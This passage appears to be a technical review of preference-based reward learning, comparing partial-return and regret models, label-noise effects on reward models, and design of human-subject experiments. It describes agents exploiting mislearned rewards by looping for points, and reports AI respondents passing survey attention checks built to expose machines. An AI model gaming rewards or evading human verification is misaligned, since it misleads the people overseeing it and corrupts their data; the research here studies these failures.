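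The proof requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic formula, and it also covers people who never make a mistake.

The partial return model is not identifiable if people answer without random error, because their answers show which segment earns more but not how much more. Suppose a van can give up immediately for −10 or drive two moves to a garage, where its trip ends. Driving is better if each move earns −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each move earns −6, for a total of −12. A rater who compares one-move clips by partial return gives the same answer in both cases, preferring a driving move to giving up because −4 and −6 are both greater than −10. Two-move clips would distinguish these cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct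 a similar problem for any fixed clip length.

Random error helps here. Under the logistic rule, people choose the driving move 99.8% of the time if it costs 4 and 98.2% if it costs 6, so the program can infer the cost from how often they choose the other move. This only works if their errors follow the assumed curve very closely. For the bet that pays 11 or −10, the program would have to distinguish an error rate of one in 60,000 from one in 8,000 to learn that the prize is 11 and not 9, and that difference determines whether the bet is worth taking.

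Partial return also fails when each segment is a single step, as in most chatbot training, because raters' choices then contain no information about the discount factor. In the tax example, the chatbot can either give generic advice worth 2 now or ask a question that leads to advice worth 5. It should ask the question if the discount factor is 0.9, which makes the question worth 4.5, but give the generic advice if the discount factor is 0.3, which makes the question worth 1.5. Raters who judge by partial return choose the generic advice 88% of the time in both cases, whereas raters who judge by regret would favor the question in the first case and the generic advice in the second.

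### Turning −1 into +1

The failure with the worst practical consequences concerns tasks that can end sooner or later depending on what the agent does. Suppose a program learns rewards for the van that are all 2 points too high, so that a move on plain road earns +1 instead of −1:

| | True rewards | Every reward raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of three plain-road moves | −3 | 3 |
| Clip of three moves, one onto a coin | −2 | 4 |
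| Chance of preferring the coin clip | 73% | 73% |
| Reaching the destination in five moves | 46 | 56 |
| Driving around for 1,000 moves without arriving | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Raising every reward by the same amount adds the same total to two clips of equal length, so the difference between them doesn't change. The program therefore can't determine which column is right from any number of answers, whether or not people make random errors. But a van trained on the true rewards drives to its destination, while a van trained on the raised ones avoids it.

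The regret model doesn't have this problem. If driving around forever were the best plan, a clip in which the van arrives would have enormous regret, and people who judged by regret would reject it.

A program that assumes partial return can avoid the problem if some clips end early. Suppose the van arrives on its first move and the program fills the other two steps with rewards fixed at 0. Raising all the other rewards by 2 then adds 2 to this clip's total but 6 to a full clip's, so the constant affects the comparison. This method assumes that people treat the time after the end as worth nothing. Knox and colleagues doubt that people always do, since finishing a task may free the agent for another one.

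Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards and made every episode the same length. If an episode can't end early, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change the best behaviour, but the agent also can't learn when to stop.

### What the van learned from people

Knox and colleagues also trained programs on the 1,812 human answers from the van study. They scored the programs' driving on a scale where random moves get 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and called scores above 0.9 near-optimal. They also split the answers randomly into equal parts and trained on each part separately to see how many answers each program needed.

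When each part held about 18 to 91 answers, the program that assumed regret reached near-optimal driving more often than the one that assumed partial return. Both programs always reached it with about 181 answers or more per part, though the regret program's score was still higher in nearly every part. So on this map, a developer with plenty of answers would lose little by assuming partial return. The task was fairly easy to learn because the reward function had only six weights.

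But this success depended on the second batch of clips, which the researchers had collected to help partial return. With only the 1,437 answers from the first batch, the partial-return program scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, and the regret program scored 0.999. The researchers then restored the second batch but left out the pairs with clips that end early, and got the same two scores. The missing information about the constant is therefore enough to explain the failure, which occurred despite more than a thousand answers from people who understood the game.

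In simulations on 100 random maps, each program learned from answers that followed its own preference model. With 30 answers, the regret program learned near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial-return program on 73. With 3,000 answers, the gap again narrowed, to 96 maps against 91. But more answers didn't help with some gambles. On ten maps where a risky exit gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, the partial-return program never learned near-optimal driving from 3,000 answers, while the regret program always did.

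Knox and colleagues gave each program answers generated by the other model. The partial-return program handled regret-based answers better than the regret program handled answers based on partial return, so assuming partial return may be safer for a developer who doesn't know how raters judge. This doesn't worry Knox and colleagues, because the human answers in their study don't look like partial return. But answers might look more like partial return when raters' instructions rule out looking ahead.

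### Mistaking advantages for rewards

If people judge by regret, a program that assumes partial return learns advantages instead of rewards, as in the example of the detour for a coin. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains why a system trained on these advantages can still behave well. If the best available move always earns 0, the highest possible total from any state is also 0, and an agent can only get it by making a best move every time. The best behaviour is therefore the same as under the true rewards, whatever the discount factor.

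The mistake can even speed up training. The true reward for a delivery comes at the end of the trip, but an advantage shows immediately whether a move was good. In the paper's simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantages than when trained on the true rewards.

This argument requires the best moves to score exactly 0. The answers don't guarantee that, because adding a constant to every score fits them equally well. Suppose a move towards the destination should score 0 and a move away −2. A van that moves away and back then loses 2 points. If the program learns scores that are 1.5 too high, the two moves score 1.5 and −0.5, so each round trip earns 1 point and the van can keep earning points without ever arriving. If the scores are too low, every loop loses points. An agent that is supposed to keep going, such as a patrol robot, may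 then learn to end its run as soon as possible.

In 1,080 simulated training runs that tested this explanation, whether the highest-scoring loop gained or lost points predicted well when treating advantages as rewards would change performance. Adding clips that end early moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

An agent avoids this problem if it takes the highest-scoring move in each state, as a chatbot can when its scores are advantages. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which move scores highest, because 1.5 is still higher than −0.5, and the agent needs no further training.

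But advantages depend on the map in a way that rewards don't. If the destination moves across town, the true reward for reaching it still applies, but the old advantages are highest for driving to the old address. A developer who mistakes advantages for rewards might not notice the error until the agent works somewhere new.

In these simulations, a program that followed the regret model exactly gave all the answers, but people in the van study corrected for a clip's starting position only about half as much as regret requires. Their judgments roughly equal minus the regret plus half the value of the starting position, and scores for individual steps can't in general reproduce that extra term. The term cancels when both clips start in the same place, so the explanation should apply best to such pairs.

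### Learning behaviour without rewards

Contrastive preference learning assumes that preferences depend on regret but does not compute state values. It measures a move's advantage by the logarithm of the probability that the agent would make it. Suppose the agent would move towards the destination 90% of the time and away 10% of the time. A clip with two moves towards the destination scores 2 × ln(0.9) = −0.21, and one with two moves away scores 2 × ln(0.1) = −4.61. The logistic rule then predicts that 98.8% of people prefer the first clip. If fewer people choose it, training makes the agent less decisive. No constant can be added to the scores, because the agent's probabilities must add up to 1.

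More recent methods also move away from partial return. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that programs learn from judgments of whole segments but then train the agent on unreliable estimates for single steps. Their method uses the advantage of the whole segment instead, and they report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks. *SP3O* (2026) assumes a preference model between partial return and regret, in which raters need to understand how the agent they are watching is likely to continue, but not what the best agent would do. This resembles the belief-based account of Dandekar and colleagues.

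*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between partial return and regret by comparing complete trajectories when it simulates human feedback. Partial return and regret rank complete trajectories from the same start the same way if chance plays no part. The disadvantage is that a judgment of a complete trajectory gives the program less information about which step was good or bad.

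### How far a small error can spread

Every model of how people choose is at least slightly wrong, so developers need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward. Most of the theory is about programs that learn from demonstrations of what to do, rather than from comparisons. The problem is similar, because both kinds of program infer rewards from behaviour using an assumption about how people choose.

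*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, some of which made their rewards easier to infer. Wrongly modeling these people as rational apart from random error harmed the inferences far more than the biases did. In one example, a person who looks only a few moves ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't foresee a larger one farther away. If the model treats them as having considered both, the inferred value of the nearby reward is almost as high as that of the distant one, or higher.

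Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However small the allowed error in a program's model of the driver, there is a possible driver within that error whose demonstrations lead the program to a badly wrong reward function. The proof constructs a driver who matches the model almost everywhere but is unusually likely to choose the exact steering angles in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a driver contrived.

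For the encouraging result, they assume that the probability of an action responds to the rewards in a well-behaved way (the technical condition is *strong log-concavity*). For example, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

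The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c is larger when an action's likelihood falls more sharply as the assumed rewards move away from the best-fitting ones. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation task. But in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, which included real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

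Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching a destination are close, but the first makes an agent seek the destination and the second makes it stay away. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour if nothing else earns a reward. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.

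Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the learned reward, as measured by this distance. This improves on *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which classed two reward functions as either equivalent or not, and so couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

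The two conclusions are compatible, because a result about what can go wrong doesn't show how often it does. Hong and colleagues found that some plausible biases did little harm in small tasks, while Skalse and Abate show that developers can't rely on this in general. The van study supports the more cautious view. Partial return predicted people's answers only modestly worse than regret did, but it produced disastrous driving without the clips that end early. A developer who checked only how well the models fitted the answers would not have predicted this.

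*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to comparisons in which the program can't observe everything and has a faulty model of how the world works. Collecting more answers reduces the part of the reward error that comes from having too few answers, but not the part that comes from the faulty model.

### Swapping the answers

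The answers themselves can also be wrong. Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment tested whether people notice a swapped reply, also measured how swapped labels affect chatbot reward models. He trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on 160,800 pairs of replies after randomly swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in up to half of the pairs. He tested both models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

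Wu measured the *reward margin*, which is how much higher a model scores the preferred reply than the rejected one on average. Fitted curves suggest that the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher, changed much less:

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
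| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Swapping 50% of the labels leaves no information in them, so the model can only guess, and 17.4 points is its whole advantage over chance. Swapping 10% removes about a twentieth of that advantage and swapping 30% removes about a quarter, which is a larger loss than 4.5 points may suggest.

The margin falls faster because random swaps make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If 90% of raters prefer one reply, the logistic rule gives it a margin of 2.20. Swapping 16.3% of the labels reduces its share to 77% and its margin to 1.21, but it still scores higher. A smaller margin does no harm by itself if a developer uses the scores only to rank replies, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

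Wu therefore also had each DeBERTa model pick the best of up to 64 replies to 200 prompts, and scored its picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. Each model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more replies, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving. The corrupted models also relied more on length, with the correlation between a reply's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. These tests measure agreement with another reward model and don't show whether people liked the replies.

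Random swaps probably understate the harm from systematic errors. Wu swapped either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed both models' ability to distinguish good replies from bad ones, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. People are more likely to be swayed by wording or presentation when two replies are close in quality, so real errors may be concentrated in the pairs where they do the most damage.

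Errors that favour one kind of reply can reverse a preference even when they are rare overall. Suppose a fifth of all pairs compare an accurate but hesitant reply with a confident but wrong one, and 70% of careful raters would choose the accurate reply. If 16% of all labels are swapped at random, the accurate reply still wins 64% of these comparisons. If the same number of swaps all fall within this fifth of the data, they affect 80% of its labels, and the accurate reply wins only 38%. The program will then learn to score confident mistakes higher, and more labels of the same kind will reduce the statistical uncertainty in that ranking.

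Wu could measure the damage because he kept the original labels for testing. A developer usually tests a reward model on held-out answers from the same raters. If those raters favour confident mistakes, the held-out answers will contain the same error, and a model that has learned it will appear accurate.

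## How to design an experiment that separates the accounts

A preference model can predict a rater's answers well and still be wrong about how that rater chooses, because rival accounts predict the same choice for most pairs of clips. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to find pairs for which they predict different choices. The van studies did this for summed reward and regret, but could not separate regret from change in expected return and did not test the peak-end rule. One study in the same game could compare all four accounts.

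### Seven kinds of pairs

Subjects would first learn the game's rewards, so that the experimenter knows what each event is worth to them. They would then answer the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" about seven kinds of path pairs.

Two kinds need tunnels. Suppose a van that enters a tunnel comes out either one move or nine moves from the destination, with equal chances, and neither exit is near another entrance. The exits are worth 50 and 42, or 46 on average, and the move into the tunnel subtracts 1, so entering is worth 45. A van four moves from the destination should therefore drive on, which is worth 47, but a van eight moves away should enter, because driving on is worth only 43.

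The table gives the share of people who should prefer clip A under each account, with the rewards at face value. Under the peak-end rule, a clip's value is the average of its most extreme reward and its last reward.

| Pair | Clip A | Clip B | Summed reward | Regret | Change in expected return | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Two moves towards the destination | Two moves away from it, ending on a coin | 27% | 95% | 95% | 38% |
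| Lucky tunnel | Enters a tunnel four moves from the destination, comes out one move away | Drives on | 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| Unlucky tunnel | Enters a tunnel eight moves from the destination, comes out nine moves away | Drives on | 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Roadblock | Hits a roadblock on brick (−3), then makes two plain-road moves | Makes two plain-road moves, then hits a roadblock on brick | 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
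| Extra move | The same moves as clip B, then a correct move on plain road | Three moves worth −1, −2 and −3 | 27% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Start | Three moves from the destination, goes one step away and back | Eight moves from the destination, makes two correct moves | 50% | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Dead end | Two moves along the best route, which leads away from the marker | Two moves towards the marker, into a dead end | 50% | 98% | 98% | 50% |

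Each subject should judge both tunnel pairs. Somebody who finds tunnels exciting will pick clip A in both, and somebody who distrusts them will pick clip B in both. Regret and change in expected return each predict A in one pair and B in the other, so a simple liking or distrust of tunnels can't be mistaken for either. The experimenter should state the odds and also let subjects drive through a tunnel several times, because people who only read about odds choose differently from people who only experience them. Using 50/50 odds also keeps rare events out of the experiment.

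In the roadblock pair, both vans start in the same place and follow equally good routes, so only the order of events differs. A preference for clip A would fit the peak-end rule, but it would also fit a general liking for things that improve.

The last two rows address questions the van study left open. Bootstrapped return, which ignores where a clip starts, predicts that people will choose clip A 95% of the time in the start pair. If people give half credit for a good start, they should split about evenly. The dead-end pair identifies subjects who just like to see the van approach the red marker, since they would choose clip B.

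The clips should also look alike apart from the events that matter. This is easy with a van on a grid but hard with a robot. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, and each clip had its total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. An experimenter who didn't control for how the movement looked might take those answers as evidence against the summed-reward account.

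### How much one answer can show

Suppose the regret account is true and gives clip A a probability p, while a rival account gives it q. The expected evidence for regret from one answer, in units of log-likelihood, is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the coin pair, p is 0.95 under regret and q is 0.27 under summed reward, so each answer yields about 1.1 units of evidence. If the two accounts instead give 0.75 and 0.70, each answer yields about 0.006 units. The data become a thousand times as probable under regret as under summed reward at 6.9 units, which takes about seven answers to coin pairs or about 1,100 answers to pairs of the second kind. Random clips mostly produce pairs of the second kind, or pairs that separate the accounts even less.

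Real people's answers are noisier than assumed in these figures. The weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to their subjects' answers were about a third of what the rewards imply. At that scale, the two predictions for the coin pair become 73% and 42%, and the evidence drops to about 0.2 units per answer. The roadblock pair is affected more. Its evidence for the peak-end rule drops from only 0.11 units per answer to about 0.014, so it would need a very large number of answers. A larger penalty for hitting the obstacle would fix this. If the penalty were 9 instead of 3, and both routes were still the best available, each answer would yield about 0.18 units even from noisy subjects.

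Researchers also normally fit a scaling factor to each account. If an account predicts the wrong clip, its fitted factor can end up close to zero, which reduces the penalty because the account then predicts that people answer nearly at random. When the losing account predicts an even split, a coin pair yields 0.5 units instead of 1.1. The experimenter can prevent this by adding some pairs on which all the accounts agree, such as a clip in which a van takes a needless brick square at the end and one in which it doesn't. If people answer those pairs consistently, an account with a factor near zero will predict their answers badly.

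### Rehearsing with simulated people

Before recruiting anybody, the experimenter can find out whether the planned analysis would pick the right account. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the procedure, called *model recovery*:

1. Choose one account and simulate a full set of subjects who follow it, with realistic noise.
2. Fit every account to the simulated answers and note which one wins.
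3. Repeat this many times, then do the same for each of the other accounts.
4. Tabulate how often each account wins when each account is true. This table is the *confusion matrix*.

The design can recognise regret if the regret account fits better in 95 of 100 datasets it generated, but not if change in expected return fits better in half of them. An experiment without tunnels would fail in this second way, however many people took part, because each pair would have the same probability under both accounts.

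The noise in people's choices matters as much as the experiment's design. Wilson and Collins simulated people choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines, under five models of how they might learn which machine pays more often. With noisy choices, the model comparison selected the most complicated model only 30% of the time when that model had generated the data. It often selected simpler models instead, because it penalised extra parameters. With less noise, the same analysis separated the models much better. When simulating an experiment, researchers should therefore take the noise level from a pilot study or earlier data, rather than pick one that makes the design look good.

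The confusion matrix shows how often each account wins when a given account is true. After the experiment, a researcher knows which account won and needs the probability that it is true. In the noisy slot-machine simulations, a model of random button-pressing always won when it was true, but it also won in many simulations where another model was true. If the five models were equally likely beforehand, there was a 54% chance that the random model had produced the data when it won, compared with 97% for the complicated model.

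The computing involved is manageable. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of learning, simulated 1,000 data sets from each of seven models and fitted all seven models to every data set, for a total of 49,000 fits.

Model recovery can't show that the true account is missing from the list. The list should therefore include serious alternatives to the main four accounts, such as bootstrapped return, the plain average of the rewards, and the model from *SP3O*, which lies between summed reward and regret. The experimenter should also simulate answers from the best-fitting account and check that they reproduce the pattern across the seven kinds of pairs. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which a model that repeats past choices fitted better than one that responds to rewards, even though the repeating model could not produce the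 behaviour under study, which was switching after a good option turned bad.

### Repeated pairs and the ceiling on prediction

An account that predicts 74% of answers might be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent people are. Wilson and Collins note that when choices are partly random, nobody knows how well the best possible model would do. Asking people the same question twice gives an estimate of that limit.

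Suppose subjects give the same answer both times for 80% of repeated pairs. If they choose their favoured clip with probability p each time, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, so p is about 0.89. No model could then predict more than about 89% of the answers or achieve a loss below about 0.35. A coin flip has a loss of 0.69. The regret model's loss in the van study was 0.57, which would be roughly a third of the way from guessing to the best possible prediction.

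This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. If people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on others, the same 80% agreement implies a lower ceiling on accuracy but allows a lower loss, so the experimenter should estimate consistency separately for each kind of pair. People who recognise a pair may also repeat their old answer to seem consistent. Showing the repeated pairs in a second session a week later would make this less likely, as would swapping the left and right options.

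Swapping sides also exposes people who favour one button. Someone who always presses LEFT looks perfectly consistent when a pair is repeated in the same layout, but perfectly inconsistent when the sides are swapped. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised both the order of the pairs and the order of the clips within each pair, which stops a side bias from favouring one account. The bias still adds noise, so Wilson and Collins recommend including it in the model as an extra number added to the worth of the left-hand option. In their simulations, this made estimates of the other parameters much more accurate.

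Asking the same person the same question twice helps estimate the highest accuracy possible for a model that knows who is answering. For a model that treats everybody alike, the limit can be estimated by asking different people about the same pair. A large gap between these limits would mean that people differ in stable ways.

### Counting people as well as answers

Fifty answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of fifty people. Somebody who misunderstands tunnels will misjudge every tunnel pair, and somebody who likes to see parcels arrive will favour arrivals throughout. Statisticians express this with a *within-person correlation*, ρ, which measures how much more alike two answers from the same person are than two answers from different people. With m answers per person,

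effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten people give 50 answers each, for a total of 500. If ρ is 0.1, which is an assumption and not a measurement from the van game, the divisor is 5.9, and the 500 answers carry as much information as about 85 independent answers. More answers from the same ten people would add little, because the effective number can never exceed 10/0.1, or 100. If 50 people gave ten answers each, the total would still be 500, but the effective number would be about 263.

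The groups of ten in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are of the first kind, and the significance tests treated every answer as independent. With a divisor of 5.9, standard errors grow by a factor of 2.4, so a result that looks significant at p = 0.01 would have a p-value of about 0.29. The correction might be smaller here, because the groups judged the same pairs and ρ could be lower than 0.1. To decide how many pairs to use, the researchers had split answers from an earlier experiment into random batches and looked for the smallest batch size that reliably showed an effect. But those answers came from around 40 people per group, and they then collected that many answers from ten people per group.

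*Multilevel models* handle the problem by giving each person their own weights and assuming that these vary around a group average. The model estimates the average, the spread and the individual weights together. Suppose the average weight on the reward in a clip is 0.6, and one subject's answers alone suggest 1.4. If chance error in that figure is about as large as the real differences between people, the model will estimate this subject's weight as 1.0, halfway between the two. It moves estimates further toward the average for people who gave few or erratic answers.

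Such a model could show whether everyone in the van data gives half credit for a good start, or whether the half credit is an average across two groups that weight the start differently. The usual assumption that weights follow a bell curve would make two separate groups look like one widely spread group, so the experimenter should also fit a version with two groups and see which predicts better.

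Knox and colleagues held out individual answers rather than whole people for testing, so a subject's answers could appear in both the fitting and the testing data. This probably made little difference to models with one to three adjustable numbers, but a model with separate weights for each person, or a neural network, could learn individual habits and score better than it would on new people. Holding out all of some subjects' answers tests whether an account describes people in general, and holding out all the answers about a map tests whether it also applies to maps it wasn't fitted to.

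The full study might reasonably have 200 people give 60 answers each, including repeats and the easy pairs. At the same ρ, those 12,000 answers would provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Researchers should use model recovery to confirm the sample size before recruiting.

### Rules to fix in advance

A *preregistration* is a dated public plan that researchers file before they collect data. For this study, it would contain the pairs, the formula for each account, the exclusion rules, the sample size and the main comparison. The formula for the peak-end rule needs the most care, because a researcher could improve its fit after seeing the data by redefining the peak as the worst, best or most surprising moment.

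In the van study, Knox and colleagues set the pass mark for the quiz after seeing the scores, so readers can't tell what other pass marks would have shown. If they had preregistered the study, they could still have collected their second batch of answers, as long as they reported it separately.

Comprehension checks should come before the first comparison. People who fail can then repeat the lesson, and anyone who fails twice leaves the experiment before giving any answers that could influence the decision to exclude them. The experimenter shouldn't exclude anybody for their preferences, however odd, and should report the results with and without any other exclusions.

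Exclusions are most dangerous when they differ between groups. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow an account, they excluded far fewer people from the regret group than from the other two, and replaced those they excluded until each group had ten people. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but it can't guarantee that they remain comparable after different exclusions. In the display experiment, a data-management error destroyed the records of excluded subjects, so nobody can check how many there were.

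"Can't tell" answers can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In the training experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times out of 500, the regret group 9 times and the partial-return group 3 times. The untrained subjects presumably gave up on hard pairs that trained ones could work out, so discarding these answers may leave the control group with a slightly easier set of pairs. The plan could require a result to hold both when these answers are dropped and when they are counted as even splits. SAME should remain a separate button, because several accounts predict a tie for particular pairs, whereas "can't tell" may only mean that the subject was confused.

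### Who is answering online

Most of this research relies on paid participants from sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and AI systems can now complete studies in their place. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks. It also handled logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions designed to expose a machine. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

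The experiment shows what an AI respondent can do but doesn't measure how many are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat several distinct risks as one. One member of Rothschild's group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, though that doesn't make them wrong. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study whose answer was "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, but Natalia Pinzón, who studies online survey data and was not involved, called the work rigorous. She thinks the broader problem is coordinated fraud by humans, some of whom use language models.

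The evidence for human fraud is older and more concrete. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys, and posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

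Comprehension checks screen out careless humans but may increase the share of AI agents in the sample. Suppose 5 of every 100 recruits are AI agents that pass every check, while only 35% of the humans pass, as in the van study. The agents then make up 13% of the final sample. They would probably also answer more consistently than people, which would raise the apparent limit on how well any account can predict answers and favour whichever account the agents happen to follow.

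No website check will reliably rule out AI respondents and fraud for long. A better safeguard is to run part of the study with perhaps 40 people in a supervised room with no other devices. If their fitted weights match those of the online sample, AI respondents and fraud are unlikely to explain the result. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, since people who come to a laboratory differ from online workers in other ways.

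### Language models in place of people

Some researchers would deliberately use language models as subjects. *Employing large language models in survey research* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2023) discusses the potential of having models generate survey responses, which would be far cheaper than paying people. But in a study of how people form preferences, the models would replace the people whose preferences the study is meant to measure.

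Labels computed from a formula can't show how people form preferences. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used labels computed from the true reward function to avoid collecting human preferences. This is a sensible way to test a learning program, but labels computed from regret, for example, will always favour the regret account, even if people don't judge by regret.

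Unlike a formula, a language model could in principle give answers that surprise the experimenter, but its answers could also match human ones for the wrong reason. Knox and colleagues published their dataset along with the paper, so a model may have learned about regret and the van game in training. Developers also train chatbots on human comparisons, often with a preference model built in, and this may shape how the chatbots compare clips.

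Another weakness of language models as subjects is that their answers vary less than people's. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers that people had written before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models, and found the models' answers more alike and more positive, particularly in descriptions of social groups. A study of whether some people judge by decisions and others by outcomes depends on the differences that such answers lack. Asking one model 500 times doesn't produce 500 subjects either. The formula for clustered answers counts the model as one person, and with a ρ of 0.1, even unlimited answers from one person carry only as much information as ten independent answers.

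Language models can still help before the experiment starts by finding ambiguous instructions, testing the software, and predicting how people will answer each kind of pair. The experimenter could use a new map for which nobody has published answers, file the predictions with the preregistration, and then compare them with what people choose. If the predictions match both the average choices and the differences between people, that would be a reason to trust the models for similar pairs in the same kind of game.
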